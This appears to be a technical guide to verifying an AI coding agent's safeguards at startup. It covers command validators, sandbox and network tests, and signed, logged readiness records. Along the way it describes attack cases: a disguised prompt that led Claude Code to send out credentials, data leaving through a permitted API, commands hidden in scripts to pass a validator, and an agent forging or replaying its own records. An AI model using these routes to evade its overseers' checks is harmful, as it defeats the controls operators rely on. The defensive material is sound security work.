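An operator might hope to learn from such tests how often the validator misses an attack. Under the right conditions, statistics can give an answer. Suppose the validator misses a fraction p of all bad inputs. The chance that it catches one randomly chosen bad input is 1 − p, and the chance that it catches n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

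p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a validator passes a test of n inputs without a miss, the result gives a 95% upper bound on its true miss rate. If the true rate were higher than this bound, a perfect result would have had less than a 5% chance. The bound is about 14% for 20 inputs, 3% for 100, and 1% for 300. It is roughly 3/n, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs without a miss. One miss among 100 inputs raises the bound from 3% to 4.7%.

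A validator that misses one attack in eight could therefore still get a perfect score on 20 inputs. The calculation is valid only if the company drew those inputs independently and at random from the bad inputs the agent will meet. Twenty rewordings of one planted instruction provide little more evidence than a single input, because a classifier that recognizes one will probably recognize the rest.

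A fixed startup set doesn't meet these conditions. Its designers chose clear-cut inputs so that a failure would indicate a fault and not a borderline judgment. They also kept only inputs that the validator handled correctly before launch, so any working copy should get a perfect score. Repeating the set doesn't help either, because a validator that returns the same answer to the same input provides no new information after the first day. The formula would still give a bound of 0.5% after 30 days, when a set of 20 inputs has produced 600 successes.

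Attackers make the problem worse because they don't choose inputs at random. Suppose a validator misses 1% of attacks, and an attacker sends 100 different ones. If each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. The attacker can then reuse the one that worked, and the validator will miss it every time.

Fixed rules have similar gaps, although their results are predictable. The coding agent could put the command publish-release in a script and then ask to run the script. A validator that inspects only the command line would find an ordinary file name and allow it. All four tests would still pass, because the validator is connected, applies its rule and fails closed. The weakness is in the rule, and someone has to find it by thinking about how an agent might get around the rule.

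For these reasons, the startup test set should be small and easy to interpret. The simulated attacks before launch measure resistance better, and they need fresh inputs, including some from people who know how the validator works and are trying to defeat it. The company can store the result with the threshold and the digests of the classifier's weights and the validator's rules. At startup, the check compares the stored threshold and digests with those of the loaded validator, so the operator knows whether the earlier result still applies.

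## How can an agent test its sandbox and network rules?

A validator will sometimes allow a command it should have rejected, and the sandbox and egress rules then have to limit the damage. A startup check can use the agent's own tools to try actions that should be blocked, such as creating an empty file outside the project folder, and pair each one with a similar action that should succeed.

These limits matter most when a request doesn't look suspicious. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step was to send a credentials file's contents to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defenses had nothing unusual to detect.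 Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the leak, by keeping the file out of reach and blocking the outgoing request.

### Why reading the settings is not enough

Apache Magpie, an open-source project that helps software maintainers run coding agents, checks sandboxes in two ways. Its *sandbox-lint* document describes a tool that compares Claude Code's settings file with an approved baseline. Its *Secure agent setup* guide has the agent attempt several forbidden actions from its own shell. The comparison can identify exactly which setting changed, but only the attempts show whether the sandbox blocks those actions.

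An agent's real limits can differ from its settings. A settings file may turn on Claude Code's sandbox, but if the machine lacks a program that the sandbox needs, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code runs in the mode that skips permission prompts, sandboxed commands can also reach hosts that aren't on the permitted list, unless the operator turns on a setting called strictAllowlist or a similar lock in the managed settings. Without one of these, a test request to an unlisted host would succeed, though someone reading the list would expect it to fail.

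The name of a setting can cause a mistake. Docker's *Network policies*, which documents an experimental feature for running agents in small virtual machines, uses "allowlist mode" for a policy that permits everything except the listed destinations and "denylist mode" for one that blocks everything except the listed destinations. Most people use the terms the other way around. An engineer who chose allowlist mode expecting it to permit only the listed hosts would give the agent access to most of the internet, but one test request to an unlisted host would reveal the error.

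Settings can also be stricter than they look. Apache Magpie's maintainers found that permission to read ".", the usual shorthand for the current folder, stops covering the project folder once Claude Code converts the dot to a full path. Their verification steps therefore require that reading a file in the project and writing a temporary one both succeed.

### Pairing each refusal with a success

For the coding agent, the check can request a page from each of the two hosts in the policy tests. It should pass only if the request to packages.example.com succeeds and the one to mirror.example.org fails. If both requests succeed, the egress rules are missing or too loose. If both fail, the result can't be used to judge the rules.

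A missing settings file can make both requests fail. Anthropic's sandbox runtime is a program that can enclose all of Claude Code, not just its shell commands. If the runtime's default settings file doesn't exist and the operator hasn't named another, it still starts but blocks all network access. A check that tried only forbidden hosts would pass, even though none of the operator's settings had loaded. The failed request to packages.example.com would reveal the problem. An empty or invalid settings file is easier to notice because it stops the runtime from starting.

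Both requests should use the same program. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests to permitted hosts. Common tools such as curl and npm use the proxy, but most database drivers don't, so they can't connect even to a permitted host. A test that used one of these drivers to connect to mirror.example.org would fail regardless of the egress rules.

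The type of error also helps show what blocked a request. If Claude Code's proxy refuses a host without asking the user, the program that made the request receives HTTP status 403, which means "forbidden". On Linux, a program that tries to connect directly gets an error such as "Network is unreachable". The check should pass only if it gets the specific error it expects. Websites can also return 403 themselves, so the check should confirm in the proxy's log that the proxy refused the request.

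File tests need pairs as well, because a blocked file can look like a missing one. On macOS, a sandboxed command that tries to read a forbidden path typically gets "Operation not permitted". On Linux, the sandbox may hide the path from the command, which then gets "No such file or directory". If an agent can't find a credentials file, the sandbox may be working, or the file may never have been on the machine.

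Apache Magpie tests read restrictions with a sentinel, a file that exists on the host but that the rules don't let the agent read, such as the user's shell startup file. If the agent can't read the sentinel, the test passes. If no suitable file exists, the agent reports "inconclusive" and asks the user to list the files from an ordinary terminal. An automated check should also be able to return "inconclusive" and should block startup when it does, because that result provides no evidence of confinement.

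### What Claude Code's sandbox covers

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When it is on, the operating system limits the shell commands the model runs and any programs those commands start. The sandbox works on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (Linux inside Windows), but not on Windows directly.

Many of Claude Code's other actions happen outside this boundary. Its tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. Local MCP servers have the user's full access, and so do hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments.

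A single file or website may therefore need two rules and two tests. In Apache Magpie's example, the sandbox stops shell commands from reading a credentials folder, and a permission rule stops Claude Code's Read tool from reading it. If the permission rule were missing, a test from the shell would still pass. The sandbox's list of permitted hosts also doesn't apply to the web tools, so a request to mirror.example.org could fail from the shell but succeed through the web-fetching tool.

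This sandbox doesn't restrict local MCP servers or hooks, so there are no limits on them to test. To confine them, an operator has to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime. Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended work.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the most direct case, the code was a hook in the project's settings. Anthropic fixed the flaws by delaying the processing of those settings until the user agreed. A test of the shell sandbox would not have found the flaws, and a check that started after the project had loaded would have been too late to stop the hook.

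### The documented test and where it runs

Anthropic tells users to test the sandbox by asking Claude to run a few commands. One uses touch to create an empty file called sandbox-probe in the home directory. This should fail unless the sandbox allows writes there, as it does when the user starts Claude Code in that directory. If the command succeeds when it shouldn't, the user deletes the file and runs /sandbox to check that the sandbox is on and has the programs it needs.

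Claude has to run these commands itself, because shell commands that a user types into Claude Code after an exclamation mark usually run outside the sandbox. Someone who ran the `touch` test this way would create the file and could wrongly conclude that the sandbox was broken.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the startup check launched a new sandbox for its tests while the agent's commands ran directly on the host, every forbidden action would fail in the sandbox, and the check would pass an agent with no confinement. So a test must start where the agent's actions start. The validator tests already insert a scripted tool call where the model's output normally enters, and the sandbox tests can do the same with the real shell in place of the stub. If a product has no way to insert a tool call, the check has to prompt the model to run the command, then confirm from a log that the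 agent ran exactly that command.

Even a command from the right starting point may run outside the sandbox. If a command fails inside, Claude may retry it outside unless the allowUnsandboxedCommands setting forbids this. The documentation tells users to decline the retry during the test, but in the mode that skips permission prompts, the retry runs without approval. The touch command could then fail in the sandbox and succeed outside it, so the check should look for the new file after the agent has finished rather than stop at the first error.

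Operators can also list commands to run outside the sandbox. Apache Magpie does this for gh, GitHub's command-line program, because gh needs login details that the sandbox blocks. The exception depends on the text of the whole command line, so a command that also saves gh's output to a file runs inside the sandbox. A test that recorded its result this way would be sandboxed, even though the agent's ordinary gh commands are not.

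Another protection may block the command before it reaches the sandbox. Apache Magpie describes a session in which Claude Code itself refused to list a forbidden folder because it recognized the path in the command. The operating system's sandbox had to block the access only when a short Python program computed a forbidden path as it ran. Similarly, Apache Magpie's test request to example.com fails because a permission rule forbids the curl command. This test is evidence that the permission rule works, but it would pass even with no network limits. To test those limits, the check needs a request that the permission rules allow.

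### The firewall in Claude Code's development container

A development container, or dev container, is a container that holds a project and the tools for working on it. When Claude Code runs inside one, the container's network rules also apply to Claude Code's file and web tools, local MCP servers and hooks. Anthropic publishes a working example with a firewall script called init-firewall.sh, which sets the egress rules and then tests them. The script needs two extra permissions, NET_ADMIN and NET_RAW, to change the rules. The example is not a maintained product, so a company that copies it has to review and update its own copy.

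The script does the following:

1. It clears the container's firewall rules, but restores the ones that Docker uses to look up names.
2. It permits name lookups, SSH connections (often used for remote logins and for Git) and traffic within the container.
3. It downloads GitHub's published address ranges and adds those for GitHub's website, programming interface and Git service to a list of permitted addresses. If the data are missing or malformed, it stops with an error.
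4. It looks up the addresses of eight other hosts, including the npm package registry and Anthropic's programming interface, and adds them to the list. It also permits the local network between the container and its host.
5. It blocks all traffic by default, makes an exception for outgoing connections to the listed addresses, and adds a rule that rejects any other outgoing connection immediately.
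6. It requests a page from example.com, which isn't on the list, and one from GitHub's programming interface, which is.

The script prints an error and exits with a failure code if it can reach example.com, which should be blocked, or can't reach GitHub, which should be allowed. The container's configuration runs the script each time the container starts and makes the editor wait for it to finish.

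An operator who starts agents automatically should launch each one only if the script's exit code shows success. The script has to download GitHub's addresses before it blocks the network, so if the download fails, the script exits early and may leave a new container with an open network.

The negative test could be stricter. The script counts any failure to reach example.com as a successful block, even if the site is down or the name lookup failed. The GitHub test rules out a total network failure, but not a problem specific to example.com. The script makes its requests with curl, which returns code 6 when it can't find a host's address, 7 when it can't connect and 28 when it runs out of time. Because the firewall rejects forbidden connections immediately, a correct block should produce code 7. A revised script could accept only that code and treat other errors as inconclusive.

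The two test requests start inside the container, like the agent's traffic, but they run with administrator rights, while the agent runs as an ordinary user. This makes no difference for rules that apply to the whole container. If an operator adds a rule or proxy setting for one user, the tests should run as the agent's user. An operator who wants to repeat the tests later should put them in a separate script, because the full script begins by clearing the rules.

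### What two web requests leave untested

The two requests show that the firewall treated one forbidden host and one permitted host correctly. They are good at detecting a firewall that never loaded, which is probably the most common serious fault. They give much less evidence about whether the rules are complete.

Both requests use HTTPS, the protocol for secure websites, so they don't test other protocols. A firewall can block HTTPS correctly and still permit others, sometimes on purpose. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, *Development containers*, lists outgoing name lookups among the connections that the example firewall permits, and the script also permits SSH. Each permitted protocol needs a reason and its own tests. For example, if the coding agent reaches its code server over HTTPS, the company could remove the SSH rule and confirm that an SSH connection to a test server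 fails.

Products also differ in which traffic they let out. Claude Code's proxy carries only TCP, the protocol beneath most web traffic. Docker blocks even direct TCP connections to external services, so traffic can leave only as HTTP or HTTPS through its proxy. A company that moved the coding agent from one product to another would need to revise the expected results.

A firewall may also keep separate rules for IPv4 and IPv6, the two kinds of internet address. An ordinary web request uses whichever works, so a pair of requests may test only one set of rules. The check can repeat both requests with curl restricted to IPv4, then to IPv6. If the sandbox has no IPv6 connection, the record should mark the IPv6 tests as inapplicable, not passed.

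A startup check cannot try every destination, and how much a few refusals prove depends on the policy. If the policy blocks everything by default, example.com needs no rule of its own, so its refusal is evidence that the default works and that other unlisted hosts are blocked too. A refusal shows only that one block-list entry works when the policy permits everything by default. Docker's default policy permits traffic this way, with blocks for local and private networks. Under either policy, comparing the digest of the full list with an approved value is a better way to detect an unwanted entry than trying more hosts.

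Even a correct list of permitted destinations can allow too much, because the agent can use a permitted service in ways the operator didn't expect. Anthropic describes such a case in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. An outside researcher reported that data could leave through Anthropic's API, which the product needs. The sandbox worked as designed, and the proxy correctly found the destination on the list. Both of the firewall script's tests would have passed. Anthropic now advises treating each permitted destination as permission to use every function available there. It also added a proxy that accepts requests to its API only if they carry the session's own credentials.

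Proxies have limits too. Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks connections based on the hostname a program supplies and, by default, doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Docker also warns that its network filtering restricts destinations but doesn't inspect content. Anthropic reports that established isolation software has been dependable across its products, and that its own custom proxy failed in the Cowork case. A startup check can confirm the proxy's version and test for flaws that the developers have already fixed, but it can't discover unknown ones.

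Claude Code added one such fix in version 2.1.284. Its proxy used to connect to whatever address a permitted hostname resolved to. It now refuses a hostname that resolves only to local addresses, such as those of the user's own machine, with a few exceptions like `localhost`. A company could permit a test hostname that resolves only to such an address and confirm that the proxy refuses it. The refusal includes the type of address, so the check can distinguish it from an ordinary block.

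### A set of tests for the coding agent

The table assumes that the coding agent's commands run in a sandbox that hides files outside the project, except those its programs need. All web traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, and the proxy looks up hostnames itself. The company has also prepared three harmless targets: a decoy file containing random text, a small file on the package server and a test server on its internal network.

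| Test | Action and where it runs | Expected result | Confirmation from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied write | In the sandboxed shell, create a randomly named file in the home directory and another in the project folder | Only the file in the project folder appears | A program on the host looks for both files, because network logs don't cover file access |
| Denied read | In the sandboxed shell, and again with the file-reading tool, read the decoy file and an ordinary project file | Only the project file opens | A program on the host confirms that the decoy exists and that its text isn't in the agent's log |
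| Absent credential | In the sandboxed shell, list the names of the environment variables, but not their values | The list includes a harmless marker and no release token | The launcher's log shows that it set the marker, and a proxy that reads requests can confirm that a test request carried no token |
| Permitted host | In the sandboxed shell, fetch the small file from packages.example.com | The file arrives with the expected digest | The proxy log shows an allowed request under the expected rule |
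| Blocked host | In the sandboxed shell, run the same command for mirror.example.org | The proxy refuses the request | The proxy log shows a blocked request, while a program on the host can reach the site |
| Blocked internal range | In the sandboxed shell, run the same command for the internal test server, once by address and once by name | The proxy refuses both requests | The proxy log shows two blocked requests, and the test server's log shows none from the sandbox |
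| Name lookup | In the sandboxed shell, look up a random name in a company test domain without using the proxy | The lookup fails, although the permitted-host test succeeds | The log of the company's name server shows no query for that name |

Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts, and they often hold passwords and tokens. The marker is a variable that the startup check creates, and seeing it in the list shows that the listing command works. A list without credentials doesn't prove that the agent has none, because files may contain them too. The denied-read test covers some of that risk.

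On a default installation of Claude Code, the denied-read test would probably fail in the sandboxed shell. The sandbox lets commands read most of the computer, including credential files, unless someone restricts that access. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect. An operator might not expect this, because the default limits on writing are much tighter.

The test should use a fake credential because a failed test could expose a real one. Apache Magpie tells users never to print a credential file to test whether the agent can read it. Anthropic suggests a similar test for masking, a feature that shows sandboxed commands a placeholder and has the proxy insert the real credential later. The user asks Claude to print the file and checks that the placeholder appears. But if the masking rule finds nothing to replace in the file, Claude Code by default leaves the whole file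 readable, so the test would print the real token into the conversation and possibly the log. Apache Magpie's advice is safer for a check that runs at every startup, and a fake token in a file of the same format tests masking just as well.

The agent should request the internal test server once by address and once by name, because products treat the two differently. Docker blocks private address ranges by default but skips that check for hosts the operator has permitted. In Claude Code, a permitted hostname can resolve to a private address on the company's network. The coding agent might reach its own code server this way, so the company should choose a test server that the agent never needs.

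### Using logs to confirm the results

The logs matter because the agent shouldn't be the only source of its own test results. ControlPlane, a security consultancy, makes a tool that runs inside a sandbox and reports which files, connections and other resources it can reach. *sandbox-probe* recommends asking the agent to run the tool, so that the test happens inside the agent's own sandbox. But ControlPlane says the tool doesn't yet protect against an agent that intercepts the output and rewrites it. A model could also make mistakes when summarizing a long report. A proxy log outside the sandbox avoids both problems if the agent can't edit it.

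Docker runs its proxy on the host machine and keeps a log that the network tests could use. For each requested host, the log gives the sandbox name, the rule that applied, the time of the latest request and the number of requests. It separates allowed requests from blocked ones and can be output in a machine-readable format. Because the log combines repeated requests to the same host, the startup check should read the count before and after each test. A blocked request to mirror.example.org should raise the blocked count for that host and leave the allowed count unchanged.

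If the request fails and neither count rises, it probably never reached the proxy. A permission rule may have blocked it, or the proxy may have lost its connection to the sandbox. The test is inconclusive because the failure provides no evidence about the proxy's rules.

A missing log entry is useful evidence only if the log is working. The permitted request to packages.example.com tests the proxy's log, since it should produce an entry. To test the name server's log, a program on the host can look up a second random name and confirm that it appears there. The same program can test the internal server's log by sending that server a request and checking for the entry.

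The tests should also run in every new session that gets its own process. Claude Code's subagents, which handle parts of a task, run in the same process as the main session and share its sandbox settings. Background sessions run separately, and their commands are sandboxed only if their own settings turn the sandbox on, so a pass in the main session doesn't show that a background session is sandboxed. Apache Magpie also advises repeating the tests after every Claude Code upgrade, because a new version can change how the sandbox behaves even if the settings stay the same.

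## What should the signed readiness record contain, and how is it verified?

The results of the startup tests are lost when the check exits unless it writes them to a record. The dispatcher, the program that gives the coding agent its tasks, needs this record to decide within seconds whether to send the first one. An investigator may read the same record months later, when the container is gone, to work out what the agent could have done.

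### The three fields in the original recommendation

Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest that the record include the policy's hash, the list of tools and the decoding parameters. If the company discovered in March that some of its source code had appeared on paste.example.net in January, each item would help an investigator understand a different part of what happened.

The policy digest identifies the exact rules the agent loaded, so the investigator can check whether they allowed that host. Nobody can recover a policy from its digest, so the company has to keep a copy of every effective policy it approves, filed under its digest. If the archive has no match, the agent was running rules that nobody approved.

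The tool list shows which actions were available. If it has no web-fetching tool, the investigator can concentrate on the shell. Tool names alone are weak evidence, though, because someone can change what a tool does without changing its name. The survey also advises operators to record hashes of prompts and tool manifests (the files that describe each tool), and the readiness record could include these hashes.

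The decoding parameters help the investigator rerun the model on the same input and see whether it proposes the upload again. They usually include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. A few repeats may be enough at a temperature of zero, but at a higher temperature the model's answers vary, so the investigator would need many repeats and could report only how often the model proposed the upload. The rerun also needs the same model, which none of the three items identifies.

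### Fields that a verifier needs

The dispatcher couldn't rely on those three items alone, because they don't show which agent the record came from, when it was made, or whether the tests passed. The fields below add that information. Their design is based on what a verifier (any program or person that checks the record) has to decide, not on a published standard.

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Software image digest | Identifies the exact container image, including the version of the agent's software, which affects how settings merge |
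| Model identifier | Identifies the model, preferably by a dated version, because a provider can point a general name at a new model |
| Validator versions | Connect the record to the resistance that the company measured before launch |
| Result of each test | Gives a pass, fail, inconclusive or not applicable for every named test |
| Instance identity | Identifies one running copy of the agent |
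| Time | Gives the moment when the check finished, by the machine's own clock |
| Expiry | Tells the dispatcher when to stop relying on the record |
| Nonce | Repeats a fresh random value that the verifier chose, to show that the record is new |
| Key identifier | Helps the verifier find the right public key |

The readiness record should also name the program that made it. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for signed transcripts of agent sessions, with separate fields for the agent and the recording tool. It notes that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. Including the startup check's name and version would also let the operator find every record affected by a bug in that version.

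### A record for the coding agent

Here is a record for the coding agent, with shortened digests and only some of its tests:

```
{
  "checker": "startup-check 1.4",
  "instance": "coding-agent-0412",
  "model": "example-model-2026-10-01",
  "decoding": {"temperature": 0.2},
  "policy": {"version": 42, "sha256": "a93f07c1..."},
  "tools": {"shell": "51d2e8b0...", "read_file": "c07a4419..."},
  "validators": {"command-validator": "3.1.0"},
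  "tests": {
    "policy_decisions": "pass",
    "validator_forbidden_call": "pass",
    "denied_write": "pass",
    "permitted_host_ipv4": "pass",
    "blocked_host_ipv4": "pass",
    "blocked_host_ipv6": "not_applicable"
  },
  "nonce": "7c1e90ab...",
  "time": "2026-12-07T09:00:12Z",
  "expires": "2026-12-07T17:00:12Z"
}
```

The policy digest is computed from the effective policy, after merging. The record leaves out the image digest and the key identifier because they fit better in the two layers that wrap it.

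### The in-toto statement

A company could invent its own wrapper, but in-toto, an open-source framework for verifiable claims about how software is produced, already has one that other tools can read. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement is a JSON object with four fields:

- `_type` identifies the version of the statement format.
- `subject` lists the pieces of software that the claim is about, with a digest for each.
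- `predicateType` identifies the kind of claim.
- `predicate` holds the claim itself.

The coding agent's record would be the predicate, and its container image would be the subject. in-toto matches subjects only by digest, which suits files better than running programs. If the company starts fifty agents from one image, all fifty records have the same subject, so one agent's record also matches the other forty-nine. The dispatcher therefore also has to compare the instance identity inside the predicate.

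A subject can have digests from several algorithms, and a match on any one is enough. The dispatcher should therefore accept only algorithms chosen in advance. If it accepted a broken one such as SHA-1, an attacker who built two images with the same SHA-1 digest could swap one for the other, even though their SHA-256 digests differed.

in-toto's maintainers have vetted a set of predicate types for common uses, and anyone can propose another. The existing type for in-toto test results is fairly close to a readiness record. It has fields for the overall result, the configuration, and the tests that passed, failed or produced a warning, but none for a nonce or an instance identity. The company could add these as extra fields. However, in-toto requires verifiers to ignore fields they don't recognize, so an ordinary tool would accept an old record without looking at its nonce. A new predicate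 type is safer, because a tool that doesn't know the type has no rule for accepting it.

### The DSSE envelope

An in-toto statement has no signature of its own, so signers usually put it in a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE). Sigstore's *envelope.proto*, a definition of the format from the software-signing project, gives the envelope three fields: the payload, the payload's type, and one or more signatures.

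The signature covers more than the payload. For a statement of 1,200 bytes, the signer would sign a string that begins like this:

```
DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 1200 {"_type": ...
```

The numbers are the lengths, in bytes, of the type and the payload. Signing the type prevents an intruder from presenting a signed message of another kind as an in-toto statement. The lengths fix where each part ends, so nobody can move characters from one part to the other without invalidating the signature.

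DSSE signs the payload's exact bytes, so the signer and the verifier don't have to agree on key order or spacing. The policy digest did require such an agreement, because two programs computed it separately. The verifier must read the record from the same bytes whose signature it checked. If it decoded the envelope again with different software, the two decoders might interpret a repeated field differently, and the verifier could check one record and act on another.

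Each signature can come with a key identifier, which the signature doesn't cover. The identifier is only a hint about which public key to try, and a verifier must not trust a record because of it. The Internet Engineering Task Force draft *Security Aspects of Key Identifiers on C* (2024) explains the danger of putting the identifier inside the payload. A program would have to read the payload to find the key, and its developers might let it use other fields before verifying the signature.

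An envelope can hold several signatures, and a verifier can require more than one, such as two from a list of three trusted keys. The company might want one signature from the startup check and one from the launcher on the host, so that a thief would need both keys to forge a record.

Some agent software already uses in-toto statements in DSSE envelopes for other evidence. Bernstein's *audit dsse envelope* describes using them for audit bundles. Each statement's subject lists every file in the bundle with its digest, so an auditor can match an envelope to a separately stored archive without reading the predicate. The same bundle and key always produce an identical envelope, whereas readiness records should always differ because each contains a new nonce.

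### Checking the record

When a new agent starts, the dispatcher generates a nonce, sends it to the startup check and waits for a signed record. It then runs six checks in order and sends the first task only if all of them pass.

**Signature.** The dispatcher checks the signature before relying on any field, because an intruder could have forged the contents. The check detects alterations, such as a `denied_write` result changed from "fail" to "pass".

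**Trusted key.** An intruder can generate a new key pair and sign a forged record with it, and the signature will be valid. The dispatcher therefore needs its own list of the public keys it trusts for readiness records. The list shouldn't include keys that the company uses for anything else. If it included the build system's key, for example, anyone who could get a file signed during a build might be able to forge a record that the dispatcher would accept.

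**Nonce and time.** In a replay attack, an intruder resends an old but genuine message. Suppose the sandbox worked yesterday but is off today. Yesterday's record has a valid signature from a trusted key, but its nonce doesn't match the one the dispatcher sent this morning, so it fails verification. If a script returns the last saved record to avoid a slow check, that record fails for the same reason.

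The nonce has to be unpredictable. If the dispatcher counted upward, an intruder could collect signed records for the next hundred numbers while the protections were on and use them later. A random 128-bit value that the dispatcher accepts only once prevents this.

The dispatcher can also limit the delay by its own clock. If it sends the nonce at 9:00 and requires an answer by 9:02, a valid answer by then shows that the startup check signed the record within those two minutes, even if the agent's machine has the wrong time. The time in the record is more useful to the investigator, who never issued a nonce. Where one service verifies records for several dispatchers, it can report the nonce it finds in each record and leave the dispatcher to compare it with the one it sent. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft on similar evidence in requests for digital certificates,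 describes this division of roles between the verifier and the party relying on the result.

A fresh nonce shows that the signature is new, but not that the tests were run recently. A startup check could sign its morning results again in the afternoon with a new nonce. Microsoft's *0009 rfc 9334 rats architecture alignment* (2025) identifies a similar gap in the company's governance toolkit, whose nonce tied a response to a particular challenge but did not explicitly prove that the evidence was fresh.

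The startup check can close much of this gap by using the nonce in the tests. For instance, it could compute its test session's identifier as a digest of the nonce and the words "validator test". When the validator blocks the forbidden call, the identifier appears in the audit log on another machine. Nobody could have known the identifier before the dispatcher chose the nonce, so the dispatcher can search the log for it to confirm that the test ran after that point. The startup check can derive the random names of its test files and test lookups in the same way.

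The record should include the **instance identity**, because a badly configured agent could forward the dispatcher's nonce to a healthy one and return the healthy agent's record as its own. The signature, key, nonce and time would all be correct. If the launcher has identified the agent to the dispatcher as coding-agent-0412 and the record names coding-agent-0388, the dispatcher can detect the substitution. The startup check must also get the identity from the launcher. If it copied the name from the request, the healthy agent would sign a record in the other's name.

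**Approved digests.** A record can accurately describe the wrong configuration, so the dispatcher compares the policy digest with its approved value. With the stray project file from the earlier example, the record would reach this step with every test passed, and only the policy digest would differ. The dispatcher also checks the digests of the image, model, tools, validators and decoding parameters against their approved values.

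The dispatcher should compare whole combinations of fields, not one field at a time. During an upgrade, the company might approve the old image with policy 41 and the new image with policy 42. A dispatcher that checked each field separately would also accept the old image with policy 42, an untested combination.

**Required tests.** A record can show no failures and still be incomplete. The startup check might crash before the network tests and sign what it had, or an engineer might delete a test that kept failing. The dispatcher therefore needs its own list of required tests, and should send work only if the record shows a "pass" for each one, or "not applicable" where the list allows it. in-toto similarly recommends writing rules so that ignoring a piece of evidence can never turn a refusal into an approval. "Send work unless a test failed" breaks this rule because it would accept an empty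 list of tests.

### Where to keep the signing key

The coding agent's shell can run any command. If the shell can read the signing key, the agent, or an attacker who has tricked it, can forge a record that passes verification. The key therefore cannot be kept in an environment variable or a file inside the container.

A signing key stored in a file elsewhere on the host may be safe only while the sandbox works. If the launcher has fallen back to running commands directly on the host, the agent may be able to read the file and sign a false record that the sandbox tests passed. The key's protection must therefore not depend on the sandbox or any other control that the record covers.

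The company could keep the key in a small signing service on another machine, or on the host if the agent runs in a virtual machine. The agent's tools should have no route to the service. A service that signs whatever it receives is hardly better than a key the agent can read, since the agent could send it a false record. The service should accept requests only from the startup check, sign one record per nonce, and fill in what it can observe directly, for example by getting the instance identity from the launcher and reading the proxy's log.

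Birkholz, Heldt and Steele describe protections for signing keys that range from ordinary process isolation, for development, to tamper-resistant hardware. They also note that a key generated elsewhere must be kept secret on its way to the machine. Generating the key on the machine avoids that transfer, but the operator then needs a way to verify that the public key it registers belongs to that machine and not to an intruder.

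If a thief copies the key, forged records look the same as genuine ones. The draft's remedy is to reject records signed after the theft. But the thief can backdate a forged record, so this works only if someone else tracks when each record first appeared.

### An append-only log on another machine

The investigator needs the record to outlast the container, so the startup check should send it to an append-only log on another machine, where entries can be added but not changed or deleted. It should send failed results too. If an agent failed its check at 9:00 and passed at 9:10 after someone loosened the tests, the investigator most needs the 9:00 record. The launcher should also log each launch there, so the investigator can notice when an agent skipped its check and left no readiness record.

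Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend hash-chained logs, in which each entry depends on all the earlier ones. If rₙ is the nth record and H is the hash function, the log stores with it the digest

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Editing record 5 changes h₅, which changes h₆, and so on to the end of the log. Anyone who noted the latest digest beforehand can see that something has changed.

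The chain doesn't protect the log from an administrator unless someone outside the system has recorded one of its digests. Otherwise, the administrator could edit record 5 and recompute the digests from there on, or remove the last ten records and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. Bernstein includes the latest digest of its log's chain in each signed audit bundle, so an auditor who keeps the bundles can use those digests to detect a rewritten log.

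The readiness record covers only the start of the agent's work. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, proposes a signed receipt for each later decision to allow or deny an agent's use of a tool. Each receipt records the decision-maker, the tool, the result and the time. An investigator with both the record and the receipts could see which policy the agent started with and what the policy engine then decided under it.

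### What a transparency log adds

The company runs its own log, so an outsider has to trust the company not to rewrite it. A transparency log reduces that need because it is append-only, outsiders can check it, and a separate operator often runs it. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out an internet standard for such services. The company submits a signed statement. The service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its published rules for accepting entries. It then adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the log contains the statement. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt without contacting the service.

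The proof is short because the log is organized as a Merkle tree. The service computes a digest of each entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and continues until one digest, the root, represents the entire log. In a log of eight entries, the proof for one entry consists of three other digests. The verifier combines the entry's digest with each of the three in turn and checks that the result matches the root the service signed. For about a million entries, a proof needs only 20 digests.

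The log also gives each record a registration time that doesn't depend on the company. If a thief uses a stolen key in June to sign a record dated January, the log shows that the record first appeared in June. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele point out that a signer, here the company, can later disown a record by claiming that someone stole the key, or dispute when it was signed. A receipt from before the alleged theft makes that much harder.

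A service could still cheat by showing customers one history and regulators another. The standard calls this equivocation and requires a data structure that prevents it. Everyone who reads the log must see the same entries in the same order, and auditors must be able to repeat the service's checks on each entry.

A false record still gets a valid receipt. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable." The company can't later replace the false record with a better one.

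The standard requires the COSE signing format, so a company that uses DSSE would have to sign a second time, with the in-toto statement or its hash as the payload. The service may also issue receipts some time after registration, so an operator who wants agents to start quickly should let the dispatcher decide without one. An ordinary log on a well-protected machine is probably enough for a company that only wants to check its own agents, but the case for a transparency log is stronger when customers or regulators have to rely on the records.

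### What to leave out

The record should contain no passwords, tokens, user data, file contents or full prompts. An entry in an append-only log is hard to remove, and if the log is public, many people may have copied it. Test names and results are enough, without the command output.

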